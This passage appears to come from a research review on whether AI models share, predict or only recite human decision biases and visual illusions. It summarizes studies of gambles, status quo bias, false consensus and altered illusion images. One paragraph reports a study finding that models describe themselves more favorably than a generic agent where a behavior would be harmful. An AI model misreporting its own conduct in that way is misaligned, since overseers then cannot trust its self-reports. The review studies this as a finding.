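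With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. When electric shocks replaced the candies, so that participants were choosing what to avoid, the correlation was 0.87. People's rankings of the candy choices correlated at 0.98 with models in which the chooser acts rationally. People thus interpret others' behavior as if it were rational, although their own choices between gambles are often irrational.

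A model might learn this assumption from human writing, which contains people's beliefs about each other. That would explain why GPT-4o matched people so well here and so poorly on the gambles. Testing whether a model can predict biases therefore requires data on what people do, not just on what they believe about each other.

### Newer models

Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 have tended to measure either the models' own choices or their predictions of people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured models' own choices and found two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came close to maximizing expected payoff and were less affected by the order or framing of the options. Conversational models were sensitive to both and sometimes deviated from the rational answer as people do. None of the models was fully human-like. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*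 (2026) also found that models' choices were consistent with maximizing some measure of value, though context shifted them in predictable ways.

Models also depart from the rational answer in ways that differ from people's. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), newer OpenAI models gave losses less weight than equal gains in a gambling task, the reverse of loss aversion. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a statistical model to choices in a task with colored boxes to separate color preferences from attitudes to risk. Google's Gemini favored red boxes, while DeepSeek avoided them almost as strongly. All the models tested distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely.

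If a model shows a bias that people lack, or have in the opposite direction, the bias cannot come from predicting people accurately. It could come from predicting them inaccurately, and testing for this would require asking the same model to predict people's judgments.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison, using behavior other than gambling. It asked models how they would behave and how a generic agent would behave, then compared both answers with what the models did. The models' descriptions of themselves were largely generic, and their answers about a generic agent predicted their behavior at least as well as their answers about themselves. Where a high rate of some behavior would be harmful, models gave lower rates for themselves than for the generic agent, by 0.15 when they answered in the abstract and by 0.09 when they had information about the test items.

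A gap of this kind shows that models describe themselves favorably, not that they have a separate judgment. A model that describes itself as immune to a bias may be doing the same. To test a model's own judgment, an experiment should therefore have the model make the choice instead of asking what it would choose.

### Telling the model whom to be

Some researchers add an instruction about the role the model should play. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) uses this approach to study status quo bias, the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place. A chatbot gave each of 1,100 people one of three decisions: how to divide a road safety budget, where to invest, or which of two college jobs to take. For some participants, one of the options was the current arrangement. In the budget problem, after a simple conversation,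 51% chose to give 60% of the money to car safety when that was the existing split, compared with 14% when the existing split was even.

The researchers then had models stand in for each participant, using that person's demographic details and conversation with the chatbot. They tried three levels of instruction. The first told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. The second told it that it was human and should answer as naturally as in everyday life. The third told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, including status quo bias, and to favor intuitive, sometimes irrational judgments.

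The table shows the size of the bias, measured by Cohen's h, for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the simpler of two kinds of conversation. Cohen's h compares two percentages and ranges from 0, when they are equal, to about 3.14, when everyone chooses an option in one condition and nobody does in the other.

| Decision | People | Research participant | Natural human answers | Told to be biased |
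|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

A value of 2.78 means that about 99% choose an option when it is the status quo and 1% when it is not. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 therefore showed nearly the largest possible effect on the investment decision, where people showed no reliable bias. It followed the instruction, but its exaggerated bias was a poor prediction of how people behave.

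Pilli and Nallur report that the first two instructions reproduced the human biases with perfect precision. Their measure only checks whether a bias that appears in the model's answers also appears in people's. When the prompt did not mention bias, GPT-4.1's effect on the college job was six times the human one, and this still counts as a success. But on the investment decision, the model correctly showed almost no effect. The results are mixed evidence that GPT-4.1 models the bias rather than giving a stock answer to any choice between staying and leaving.

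The model also made little use of information about the person whose decisions it was predicting. At best, GPT-4.1 predicted individual decisions with a precision of 0.69, and precision fell only slightly when the researchers replaced participants' side of the conversation with random text. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, by the same researchers, also found that using the conversation helped only on some problems.

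In both studies, models of the GPT-4 generation reproduced human biases better than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5's own choices are more rational, as those of other reasoning models seem to be, its predictions of people may reflect those choices. Asking GPT-5 for its own judgment would help to test this. Pilli and Nallur came close to asking such a question when they removed the role, the demographic details and the conversation, leaving only the decision. GPT-4.1 still gave biased answers. But the college problem begins by telling the reader that they are an assistant professor, so even this version gives the model a role.

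Instructions to be rational have also had limited effects. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate human biases. Six concerned preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are. Larger and newer models tended to give more human-like answers on preferences but more rational answers on beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions.

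Bini and colleagues then added one sentence at the start of the prompt. Telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Telling it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences and had no significant effect on beliefs. If the models had a rational judgment of their own, separate from their model of ordinary people, the two roles should have produced very different answers, but the share of rational answers on preferences differed by only about eight points. The models may have had the biases themselves, or they may have reproduced known answers to familiar questions in either role.

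A longer instruction made the models' answers worse. It summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and told the models to avoid those errors. On the three questions most closely related to the findings, rational answers fell by about 29 points. Yechiam and Tarabeih similarly found that loss aversion rose after models had read reports of it, but here the prompt told the models not to behave that way.

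Several of the same models gave human-like answers in this study and highly rational ones in that of Liu and colleagues. Differences in the prompts could explain this. Bini and colleagues used well-known questions and had the model state its choice before explaining it. Liu and colleagues used thousands of obscure gambles, gave the model the goal of earning the most money and, in the runs that produced rational answers, had it reason first. Neither set of answers can count as the model's own judgment until someone tests how much the answers depend on these details.

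### When a choice colors the prediction

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. If models do the same, asking a model for its own choice and its prediction of people's choices in one conversation will make the two answers more alike. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested models for the effect with four stories from the original 1977 study. In one, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three.

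The researchers had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral play 40 student characters. They had planned to compare characters who chose differently, but the models' choices varied too little. GPT-4 chose individual papers for all 40 characters. So the researchers assigned the choice, telling the model which option it had picked and asking what percentage of people would agree.

The measure was the estimated support for an option when the model had supposedly chosen it, minus the estimate when it had supposedly chosen the alternative. In the term paper story, the difference was 20 points for Claude 3 Opus (60% versus 40%) and almost zero for GPT-4. The largest difference was 40.5 points, for Mixtral in the supermarket story. Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories.

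Some of this could be reasonable, because a person with no other information can treat their own choice as a sample of one. If they start by assuming that every level of support is equally likely, they should estimate two-thirds support for an option they chose and one-third for an option they rejected, a difference of 33 points. Most of the differences were smaller, but the situations were everyday ones, so the models' training text should have contained other information about them.

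Because the choices were assigned, the experiment shows that a choice stated in the prompt affects a model's prediction, but not that the model's own judgment does. Reasons in the prompt had an even stronger influence. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice in the supermarket story, the effect reversed in all four models, reaching −33 points for Mixtral. The estimates followed the most recent argument in the prompt, which is a good reason to ask for choices and predictions in separate conversations.

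### Wording the questions and collecting human data

A cleaner version of the own-judgment question would ask the model to choose between the two options, without giving it a role, a payment or a stated goal. The prediction question would describe the people whose answers the researcher has and ask what percentage chose each option. Everything else should stay the same, including the order of the options, whether the model reasons before answering, and the language. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two models simulated people's lottery choices less accurately in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

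The percentage of times a model gives an answer when asked repeatedly may not be comparable to the percentage of people who give it, because a model with only a slight preference can choose the same option every time. GPT-4 chose individual papers for every character, but this does not mean it favored them more strongly than a class that voted 80 to 20. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many items that vary the payoffs in small steps and finding the point at which the model's choice switches.

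As with images, the human answers should come from the same items the model was given, under the same conditions. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), 100 people and models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did three risk tasks through identical interfaces. In choices13k, by contrast, people answered each problem five times with feedback, while the models had only a description. The test should also include items on which people show no bias. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 showed a bias on the investment decision that people did not have. Without that item, its answers would have looked like mere exaggerations of human bias.

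Asking people to predict each other also helps explain a model's wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues name the lack of such data as a limitation of their study. If people make the same wrong predictions as the model, the model may have learned a common belief about human behavior. If people predict the bias correctly and the model does not, its error needs another explanation, such as projection.

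With these precautions, a model that chooses consistently and accurately predicts where people will be inconsistent has shown that it can model a bias without reproducing it. Its choices might still come from predicting what a careful assistant would write, which raises the question of whether a text predictor has its own judgment. When the score for the model's own choices and the score for its predictions both match the human score, better wording cannot resolve the ambiguity, just as extra drawings could not resolve it for the Ebbinghaus figure.

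## Images altered so that no illusion remains

Altered images can expose a system that is neither subject to an illusion nor predicting it in people, but only repeating what it has learned about the figure. A genuine illusion misleads observers who trust their eyes, but in an altered image things are as they look, so it misleads observers who recognize the picture and don't check it.

HallusionBench, a 2024 collection of test images, uses edited illusions as controls when testing whether models fall for the classic figures. Sun and colleagues count 72 illusion images and 72 edited ones in the collection. Ullman later made edited images the main test. He points out that a low score on a test like HallusionBench is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed on the illusions, the edited images or both.

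### Ten illusions without the illusion

Ullman chose ten figures, including the Müller-Lyer lines, whose equal shafts look unequal because of the fins at their ends; a white grid whose crossings seem to contain gray blobs; a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit; and an elephant with an unclear number of legs. In the altered versions, the shafts have very different lengths, the grid contains real gray blobs, and the duck and the elephant are ordinary animals. Ullman also drew a simplified control for every figure except the elephant, to check that a model could answer the question at all.

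In December 2024, Ullman asked eight models plain questions about the images, such as which of two circles was bigger, and let them answer in their own words. He scored each answer himself, giving 1 if it resembled what a person would say and 0 if it did not. On the genuine illusions, a model scored 1 whether it said the red circle was bigger or only seemed bigger. A high score on these images could therefore come from having the illusion, predicting it or repeating a textbook description.

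The three scores together are more informative than any one alone. People should score 1 on the genuine illusions, the altered images and the controls. A system that reports only measured facts should score 0 on the genuine illusions and 1 on the other two. A system that recites the well-known answer to an illusion should score 1 on the genuine illusions, 0 on the altered images and 1 on the controls. A system that gives the same answer whatever the picture shows should average about 0.5 on each kind of image.

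GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini came closest to repeating memorized answers. They recognized the genuine illusions but also described most of the altered images as illusions. When the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, these three reported illusions in almost every image, while the answers of the other five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP2, barely changed. Those five also got many of the controls wrong, so their consistency is not evidence that they relied more on what the images showed.

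The three leading models also mistook some of the control images for illusions. Ullman had not expected this, and it weakens the controls, which were meant to test whether a model could answer the question when nothing in the picture suggested an illusion. The wording may be partly responsible. One question asked whether square A or square B was brighter, and the famous checker-shadow figure uses the same labels, so a model could match the question to that figure even if the picture was new to it.

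Ullman showed that the failure exists, which was his aim. His experiment used ten figures, one scorer and no human participants, so it gives little idea of how common the failure is. He suggests that the models match a picture to similar ones from their training, much as language models give the familiar solution to a puzzle even after someone has removed the difficulty.

### Asking about fact and appearance separately

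Shinozaki and colleagues offered three fixed answers (left, right or the same) to both their actual and their apparent question, and used only flat shapes. Earlier collections contained pictures of scenes, such as a row of cars that cover equal areas of the picture although the farthest looks largest. "Which car is the largest?" has two defensible answers for such a picture, because a distant car that covers the same area as a near one would be larger in the scene.

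The final set has 112 images based on 14 illusions. Each illusion appears in two genuine versions that differ slightly in angle or color. Each of these 28 genuine images has an altered counterpart, and each of the resulting 56 images has a matched control.

On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 images (75%), and Claude 3.5 did so for 17. People's most common answers scored 62.5%. The difference was clearest on the color illusions, where many people were wrong about the actual colors and the models were usually right. Judged by these images alone, GPT-4o separated fact from appearance better than people did.

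Shinozaki and colleagues then looked only at the altered versions of images that a model had got completely right. This left 21 altered images for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of images.

| Model and images | Both answers right | Only the apparent answer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, altered images | 3 of 21 | 17 | 1 |
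| GPT-4o, their controls | 11 of 21 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5, altered images | 0 of 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5, their controls | 2 of 17 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-4o's success rate was 14.3% on altered versions of images it had seemed to interpret perfectly. The most common human answer was correct for every altered image. GPT-4o's typical mistake was to answer that one disc looked bigger but the two were really the same size, which is true of the textbook figure but not of the altered image.

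The counts are small, and the images come in near-identical pairs, so GPT-4o's three successes may represent only two illusions. The gap between the model and people is too large for these limitations to matter much, and it persisted when the prompt changed. GPT-4o got 2 of 20 altered images right with a worked example in the prompt, and 3 of 14 when prompted to work through a structured check of its own reasoning.

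The controls make the explanation less certain. Removing the inducers raised GPT-4o's score from 3 to 11, so the inducers caused many of its errors, as expected if it was recognizing the figures. But it still failed on ten images that contained only two plainly different shapes. Claude 3.5 failed on almost all the controls, so the inducers can explain little of its failure.

Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may lean toward answering "same", but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a model with that preference should also say that the shapes look the same. These models usually said that the shapes looked different but were the same. They made a similar mistake with equal shapes in the controls for the genuine illusions, where GPT-4o correctly called the shapes the same but said they looked different in 5 of 28 cases, and Claude 3.5 did so in 7.

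The instructions may have encouraged this. The actual question included an instruction to answer "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which implies that the appearance is misleading. Orne called this kind of cue a demand characteristic. People received the same instructions and did not invent illusions, but the models may rely more on such hints, as they did when Ullman's prompt mentioned a visual illusion. Asking the actual question without the explanation would help to test this.

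### Graded changes and reversed questions

Sun and colleagues built a larger set, VI-Probe, with 27 figures: 11 on size or length, seven on color and nine on orientation. For each original image, they generated altered versions at ten strengths, along with controls without inducers. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

*Polarity-Flip Consistency* is the percentage of images for which a model gives opposite answers to the paired yes-or-no questions, one asking whether two shapes are the same and the other whether they differ. The answers do not have to be right. GPT-5 scored 92.3%. It answered both questions correctly for 61.2% of images, so its answers were consistent but wrong for 31.1%.

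This measure detects a model's bias toward answering "yes" but not a bias toward answering "same". A model with the second bias would say yes to the first form of the question and no to the second, and so score 100%. This matters because "same", or an equivalent such as "straight" or "aligned", is the correct answer for 25 of the 27 original figures. For the other two, the correct answer is that there is no boundary between neighboring regions. A model that always reports no difference would therefore get every original right and every altered image wrong.

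To separate the effect of the inducers from poor vision, Sun and colleagues compare two falls in accuracy. They count an image as correct only if both answers are right. The *illusion multiplier*, R, is:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| ÷ |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on the original illusions to 4.45% on the altered ones, a drop of 87.27 points. Without the inducers, it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. Dividing the first drop by the second gives an R of 1.97. The formula for R also adds 0.001 to the denominator so that it can never be zero.

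| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
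| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues treat an R well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and an R below 1 as a sign of weak vision. They used these readings to label GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models.

R is too crude to support these labels by itself. A model that always answers "same" would fall from 100% to 0% on both the illusions and the controls, which gives an R of 1. This is almost exactly Opus 4.1's score, yet always answering "same" involves no competition between memory and vision. Qwen3-VL-32B, whose R is 0.96, comes fairly close to this pattern, since it missed about three-quarters of the real differences even with no inducers in the picture.

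The formula also ignores the direction of a change. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, but its R would be the same if it had done worse by the same amount. A very weak model also gets a low R, because it gets so few of the original illusions right that its accuracy has little room to fall. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell by about 8 points on the illusions and 64 on the controls, though Sun and colleagues describe the two declines as almost equal.

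A model that ignores the sizes in the picture and says "same" 70% of the time, always answering the two forms of the question consistently, will get 70% of the originals and 30% of the altered images right, for a total of 100%. For each of GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, the two illusion scores add up to about 96%. GPT-5 said "same" far more often than Haiku did, but the scores alone do not show that Haiku was better at seeing the differences.

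Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Haiku relies on the image rather than on memory. They may be partly right. Haiku gave many contradictory pairs of answers, which count as errors, so its scores could hide some ability to tell the images apart. Without the inducers, both models clearly had that ability, with control scores that add up to 149% for GPT-5 and 145% for Haiku.

### Memory or a habit of answering "same"

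A habit of answering "same" cannot account for all of GPT-5's errors, because it should cause as many misses without the inducers as with them. GPT-5 detected 52% of the real differences when the shapes stood alone and only 4% when the inducers surrounded them.

Memory cannot account for all of the failures on the altered illusions. In the control images, which contained no famous figure, GPT-5 still missed about 48% of the real differences. Those differences would presumably have been at least as hard to see among rings or fins, so roughly half of GPT-5's failures on the altered illusions can be explained without memory. Sun and colleagues' term "complete memory override" better describes the other half.

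Even there, the inducers might act in other ways, either by cluttering the picture so that the model misses the difference and falls back on "same", or by producing a genuine illusion that hides the difference. The published dataset, *VI Probe*, lists altered Müller-Lyer images at strengths from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, which suggests that a given line is shorter than the other in some images and longer in others. If so, the real difference would oppose the illusion in half of them. If the fins make a line look 10% longer and it is really about 10% shorter, someone subject to the illusion will see two equal lines and wrongly answer "same".

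Cancellation could explain only a few errors, since it happens only when the two effects are about the same size. At other strengths, a susceptible observer would see a difference. GPT-5 averaged 4.45% correct across all ten strengths, so it can have had little success at any of them.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the change became stronger, which is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see. They also tested people on some of the images. People detected the change reliably, about 95% of the time, only beyond a certain strength, so they would also answer "same" for some of the weaker alterations.

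Two further experiments give better evidence of recognition. In one, Sun and colleagues showed the models only the inducers and asked the usual question. When shown the Ebbinghaus rings with no discs inside them, GPT-5 still answered every time that the discs were the same size, while Opus 4.1 never did. All the OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-5, also called the Müller-Lyer lines equal when only the fins remained. The Müller-Lyer result is weaker evidence, because the gaps between the fins really are equal and a model might reasonably compare them.

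In the other experiment, Sun and colleagues told the models to set aside what they knew and judge only from the image. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered images but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues take the rise as proof that GPT-5 could see the differences once the instruction suppressed its memory. But a model that switched from answering "same" to answering "different", without looking any more closely, would produce both changes. To show that it could see the sizes, GPT-5 would have needed to score high on both the originals and the altered images under the same instruction.

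The same instruction hardly affected the controls. GPT-5 remained right about all the equal shapes, and its accuracy on the unequal ones rose only from 60% to 65%. If its errors had come from a general habit, an instruction strong enough to reverse its answers on the illusions should also have corrected more of its errors on the controls. The instruction reversed its answers only when the inducers were present, which is a good reason to think that GPT-5 recognized the figures.

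Results for single figures also complicate the labels. The table shows accuracy on the two best-known illusions.

| Figure and model | Original | Altered | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus, GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Ebbinghaus, Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Müller-Lyer, GPT-5 | 100% | 1% | 55% |
| Müller-Lyer, Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| Müller-Lyer, Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 99% | 32% |

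On these two figures, Opus 4.1 fits memory override at least as well as GPT-5 does. Both models were also right about all the original controls, so R can be calculated from the same numbers. On the Müller-Lyer lines, R is about 8 for Opus and 2.2 for GPT-5. Opus's overall R of 1.01 therefore averages over figures it handles very differently. It may have a stock answer for the most famous illusions and none for the obscure ones.

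The two studies also give conflicting results for older models. In the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, removing the inducers helped GPT-4o considerably and Claude 3.5 hardly at all, which suggests that recognition caused GPT-4o's errors and some other weakness caused Claude's. On VI-Probe's size illusions, GPT-4o had an R of 1.04 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an R of 1.28, which suggests the opposite. Both models failed on most altered images in both studies, so the failure is well established, but its cause seems to depend on the figures and the question's wording as well as on the model.

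### Newer models and attempts to fix them

The DataCV Workshop (2026) held a competition to improve models' answers about classic illusions without retraining the models. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an entry that used models from Google's Gemini 3 Flash family and the VI-Probe images. Without extra tools, the models were nearly perfect on the originals and did much worse than chance on the altered images.

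Wang and Wang then let the models draw on the images. In the Hering illusion, a background of radiating lines makes straight lines look bent. To test a line, a model could draw a straight one next to it, and it usually put the new line in the right place. But even when the original line clearly curved away from the new one, the model often reported that the original was straight. Poor vision probably doesn't explain that mistake, since the model had produced a picture in which the curve was easy to see.

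Wang and Wang attribute the errors to the models' training images. Nearly every training image that looks like an illusion is one, so a model can learn to associate the look of the figure with the caption "these lines are actually straight". They did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

Another entry, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weakened the inducers before showing the image to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For size illusions, it cut out the two shapes and laid a mirror image of one over the other. If the sizes differed, a ring appeared around the edge. Without help, the model answered 63% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on a small sample. It reached 98% with the processed images, specially written prompts and a majority vote over five attempts.

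On the full test, the same system got 98.6% of the originals right but 82.4% of the altered images. The prompts probably contributed to this gap. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the prompt included the illusion's name and an instruction to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic, which favors the correct answer on the originals. The model had far more trouble without such help. This 2026 model may therefore still have been giving a stock answer, but the experiment does not separate that from weak vision.

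Newer models may have less trouble seeing plain differences. In Watanabe's tests, two later Claude models picked the larger side of control figures with a real 10% difference in 77% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When a model reliably passes the controls, a failure on the altered version is much stronger evidence that it has recognized the figure.

### From the altered image back to the original

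A model might pass the control for the altered Ebbinghaus figure but say that the discs in the altered figure are equal. A model that had the illusion, or that predicted viewers' answers well, would say that the discs differ, because small circles around the bigger disc should only exaggerate the difference. Unless clutter is hiding the difference, the model is most likely giving a stock answer.

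Wang and Wang use a similar argument against the idea that models have inherited human illusions from human writing. A designer can make people err in either direction by changing the drawing, but the models kept making the same mistake of reporting an illusion. This argument is convincing for the altered images but less so for the originals, where "same" is the correct answer and so there is no error to explain.

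Ullman argues that a model's failure on an altered image should make people doubt how it handled the original. GPT-4o gave the same pair of answers to both versions in 17 of 21 cases, and the simplest explanation is that it produced them in the same way both times. It also describes such pictures as if it recognizes them. In *Evaluating Model Perception* (Mao, 2025), 59.3% of its explanations of images from a collection of illusions contained words such as "well-known" or "famous".

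A model that fails on altered images may still be subject to the illusion. Ullman himself describes people who know the checker-shadow figure, glance at an altered version and declare that the two squares are equally bright. They are reciting a stock answer, but they are still subject to the real illusion. A model could likewise make a distorted comparison of the discs when it has to rely on the picture, and skip that comparison when it recognizes the figure. Its failure on altered images would then conceal a bias that might appear in less familiar drawings.

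The failure does undermine the claim that a model sees through an illusion. GPT-4o gave mostly the same answers for the altered images, where they were false, so its 21 correct pairs of answers are not good evidence of careful observation.

A program that counts pixels would pass this test, so passing is not evidence of being subject to the illusion. Qwen3-VL-235B correctly called the Müller-Lyer lines equal in every original image and unequal in 99% of the altered ones, as an observer without the illusion would. But it detected only 32% of the same differences when the fins were removed, so it almost certainly wasn't measuring the lines accurately, and the fins may have influenced its answers.

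Asking which disc looks bigger still cannot expose recitation, because the recited answer is right for both versions of the Ebbinghaus figure. An experimenter could fix this by enlarging the disc among the large circles until people see it as the bigger one. The recited answer would then be wrong about how the discs look as well as about their actual sizes.

Enlarging that disc in small steps would give a more precise measurement, because the size difference at which the two discs look equal to people measures how strong the illusion is. VI-Probe appears to contain suitable images, but its questions are only about whether the shapes really are equal. If a model's answers matched people's on the size difference at which the discs look equal, across many unfamiliar arrangements of rings, the model would be doing more than giving a stock answer. It could still be either subject to the illusion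 or predicting it in people.

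## Asking how an image looks after telling the model the truth

A person who measures the Müller-Lyer lines and finds them equal still sees one as longer. Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticized the island map experiment, used this fact to support his theory of vision in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999). He calls a process *cognitively penetrable* if a person's beliefs and goals can change its result in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since a new fact can lead to a new answer. Pylyshyn argues that early vision, the part of seeing that works out shapes and surfaces, is *cognitively impenetrable*. In his view, knowledge can direct attention beforehand and help a person identify things afterward, but it does not affect the processing in between.

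Researchers treat an illusion's persistence as a mark of perception because beliefs normally change in response to evidence. If people said that one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion looks longer only because they believed it was longer, measuring the lines would change their answer. Measuring changes what they say about the lines' length but not about how the lines look, so something other than belief must be producing the report. *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this illusion as a main piece of evidence that general knowledge does not affect perception.

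Other researchers dispute how far this goes. Moore (1999) replied in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* that early vision is only one component of perception. McCauley and Henrich argue that long experience can change the visual system even if a new belief cannot. In experiments presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, after a reminder of the game Pac-Man, people less often detected the Kanizsa triangle, an illusory triangle that seems to lie across three notched discs. Even so, learning that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not make them look equal.

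An experimenter can run the same test on a model by stating that the lines are equal and then asking which looks longer. If the model had picked a line because it took that line to be longer, the statement should change its answer. But a model that predicts people's reports should also keep giving the illusion answer, because people who know the lines are equal still say that one looks longer, and textbooks describe them doing so. Pylyshyn's own objection about tacit knowledge applies here too.

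### The instruction ladder

Watanabe built an experiment around this test using 25 classic illusions. He drew each in three versions: a normal one, one with the inducers reversed, and a control without them. He made four drawings of each version, varying the color, size, line width and position, for a total of 300 images. For every image, he asked a question at each of the eight levels, or rungs, of an *instruction ladder*. The table shows the rungs for the Müller-Lyer lines.

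| Rung | What the model learns first | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The line that should look shorter is slightly longer (false) | Looks |
| 0 | Nothing | Looks |
| 1 | It should not let appearances fool it | Looks |
| 2 | Nothing | Physical fact |
| 3 | The picture is an illusion | Looks |
| 4 | It is an illusion of length | Looks |
| 5 | The illusion's name | Looks |
| 6 | The lines are the same length | Looks |

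Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with step-by-step thinking off and on. He worded every question in three ways and asked each wording 16 times per image, always in a new conversation. This produced 115,200 answers for each of the four settings. When thinking was on, the model could still answer without it. Haiku used it in 99% of calls and Sonnet in 31%.

Thirteen of the illusions involve a comparison, such as which of two lines looks longer, and reversing the inducers should reverse the answer. The other 12 involve a yes-or-no question, such as whether the lines look parallel. For these, the reversed image is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer, so it can't reveal a habit of saying "yes".

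### Measuring the direction of the answers

The share of illusion answers is a poor measure by itself. At rungs −1 and 6, the question began with "Even so", which hints that the answer should be something other than "same". A model might also favor one position. For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore ignored the "same" answers and calculated a direction measure, D:

D = answers naming the illusion side ÷ all answers naming a side

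The calculation pools the normal and reversed images. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about each image, choosing one line as longer in 60 and "same" in the other 40. The top line should look longer in the normal image and the bottom line in the reversed one.

| Model's behavior | Normal image | Reversed image | Illusion side | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers "top" | 60 top | 60 top | 60 of 120 | 0.50 |
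| Follows the fins | 60 top | 60 bottom | 120 of 120 | 1.00 |
| Follows the fins but leans toward "top" | 60 top | 30 top, 30 bottom | 90 of 120 | 0.75 |

A fixed preference for "top" gives a D of 0.5, because it agrees with the illusion in one image and contradicts it in the other. This holds only if the model names a side about equally often for both images. If it said "top" 60 times for the normal image but 20 times for the reversed one, D would be 0.75, even though it never said "bottom". D measures how consistently the answers follow the inducers, not how strong the illusion is.

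For the yes-or-no illusions, Watanabe used the *stimulus effect*, the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed images minus the share on the controls. If a model reports movement in 95% of answers whether or not the picture contains the illusion, the effect is zero. A large effect is harder to interpret. Removing the radiating lines from the Hering figure presumably leaves little more than two straight lines, so the model may stop saying they look bent because it no longer recognizes the figure.

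### Fact and appearance

The models almost stopped giving illusion answers when asked about the physical fact, but gave them again when asked how the image looked. Watanabe called an illusion's effect *stimulus-driven* if the 95% confidence interval for D lay entirely above 0.5 and at least 10% of answers named a side, or if the 95% confidence interval for the stimulus effect lay entirely above zero. The last three columns of the table come from rung 6, where the model has just been told the true answer. The D for Sonnet without thinking is the average of its published values for the 13 two-sided figures.

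| Setting | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, looks | D | Stimulus-driven illusions, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 |

For Sonnet with thinking, D was 0.81 with the neutral question and 0.85 after the true answer, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was or what it was called did not reduce illusion answers either. Only the warning about appearances reduced them, especially with thinking on. The warning may have led the models to treat a question about how the picture looked as a question about fact, rather than changing how it looked to them.

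After being told the truth, Haiku without thinking gave illusion answers 71% of the time. This is not strong evidence that the illusion persisted, because D was close to 0.5, meaning that the model's choice of side hardly depended on the inducers.

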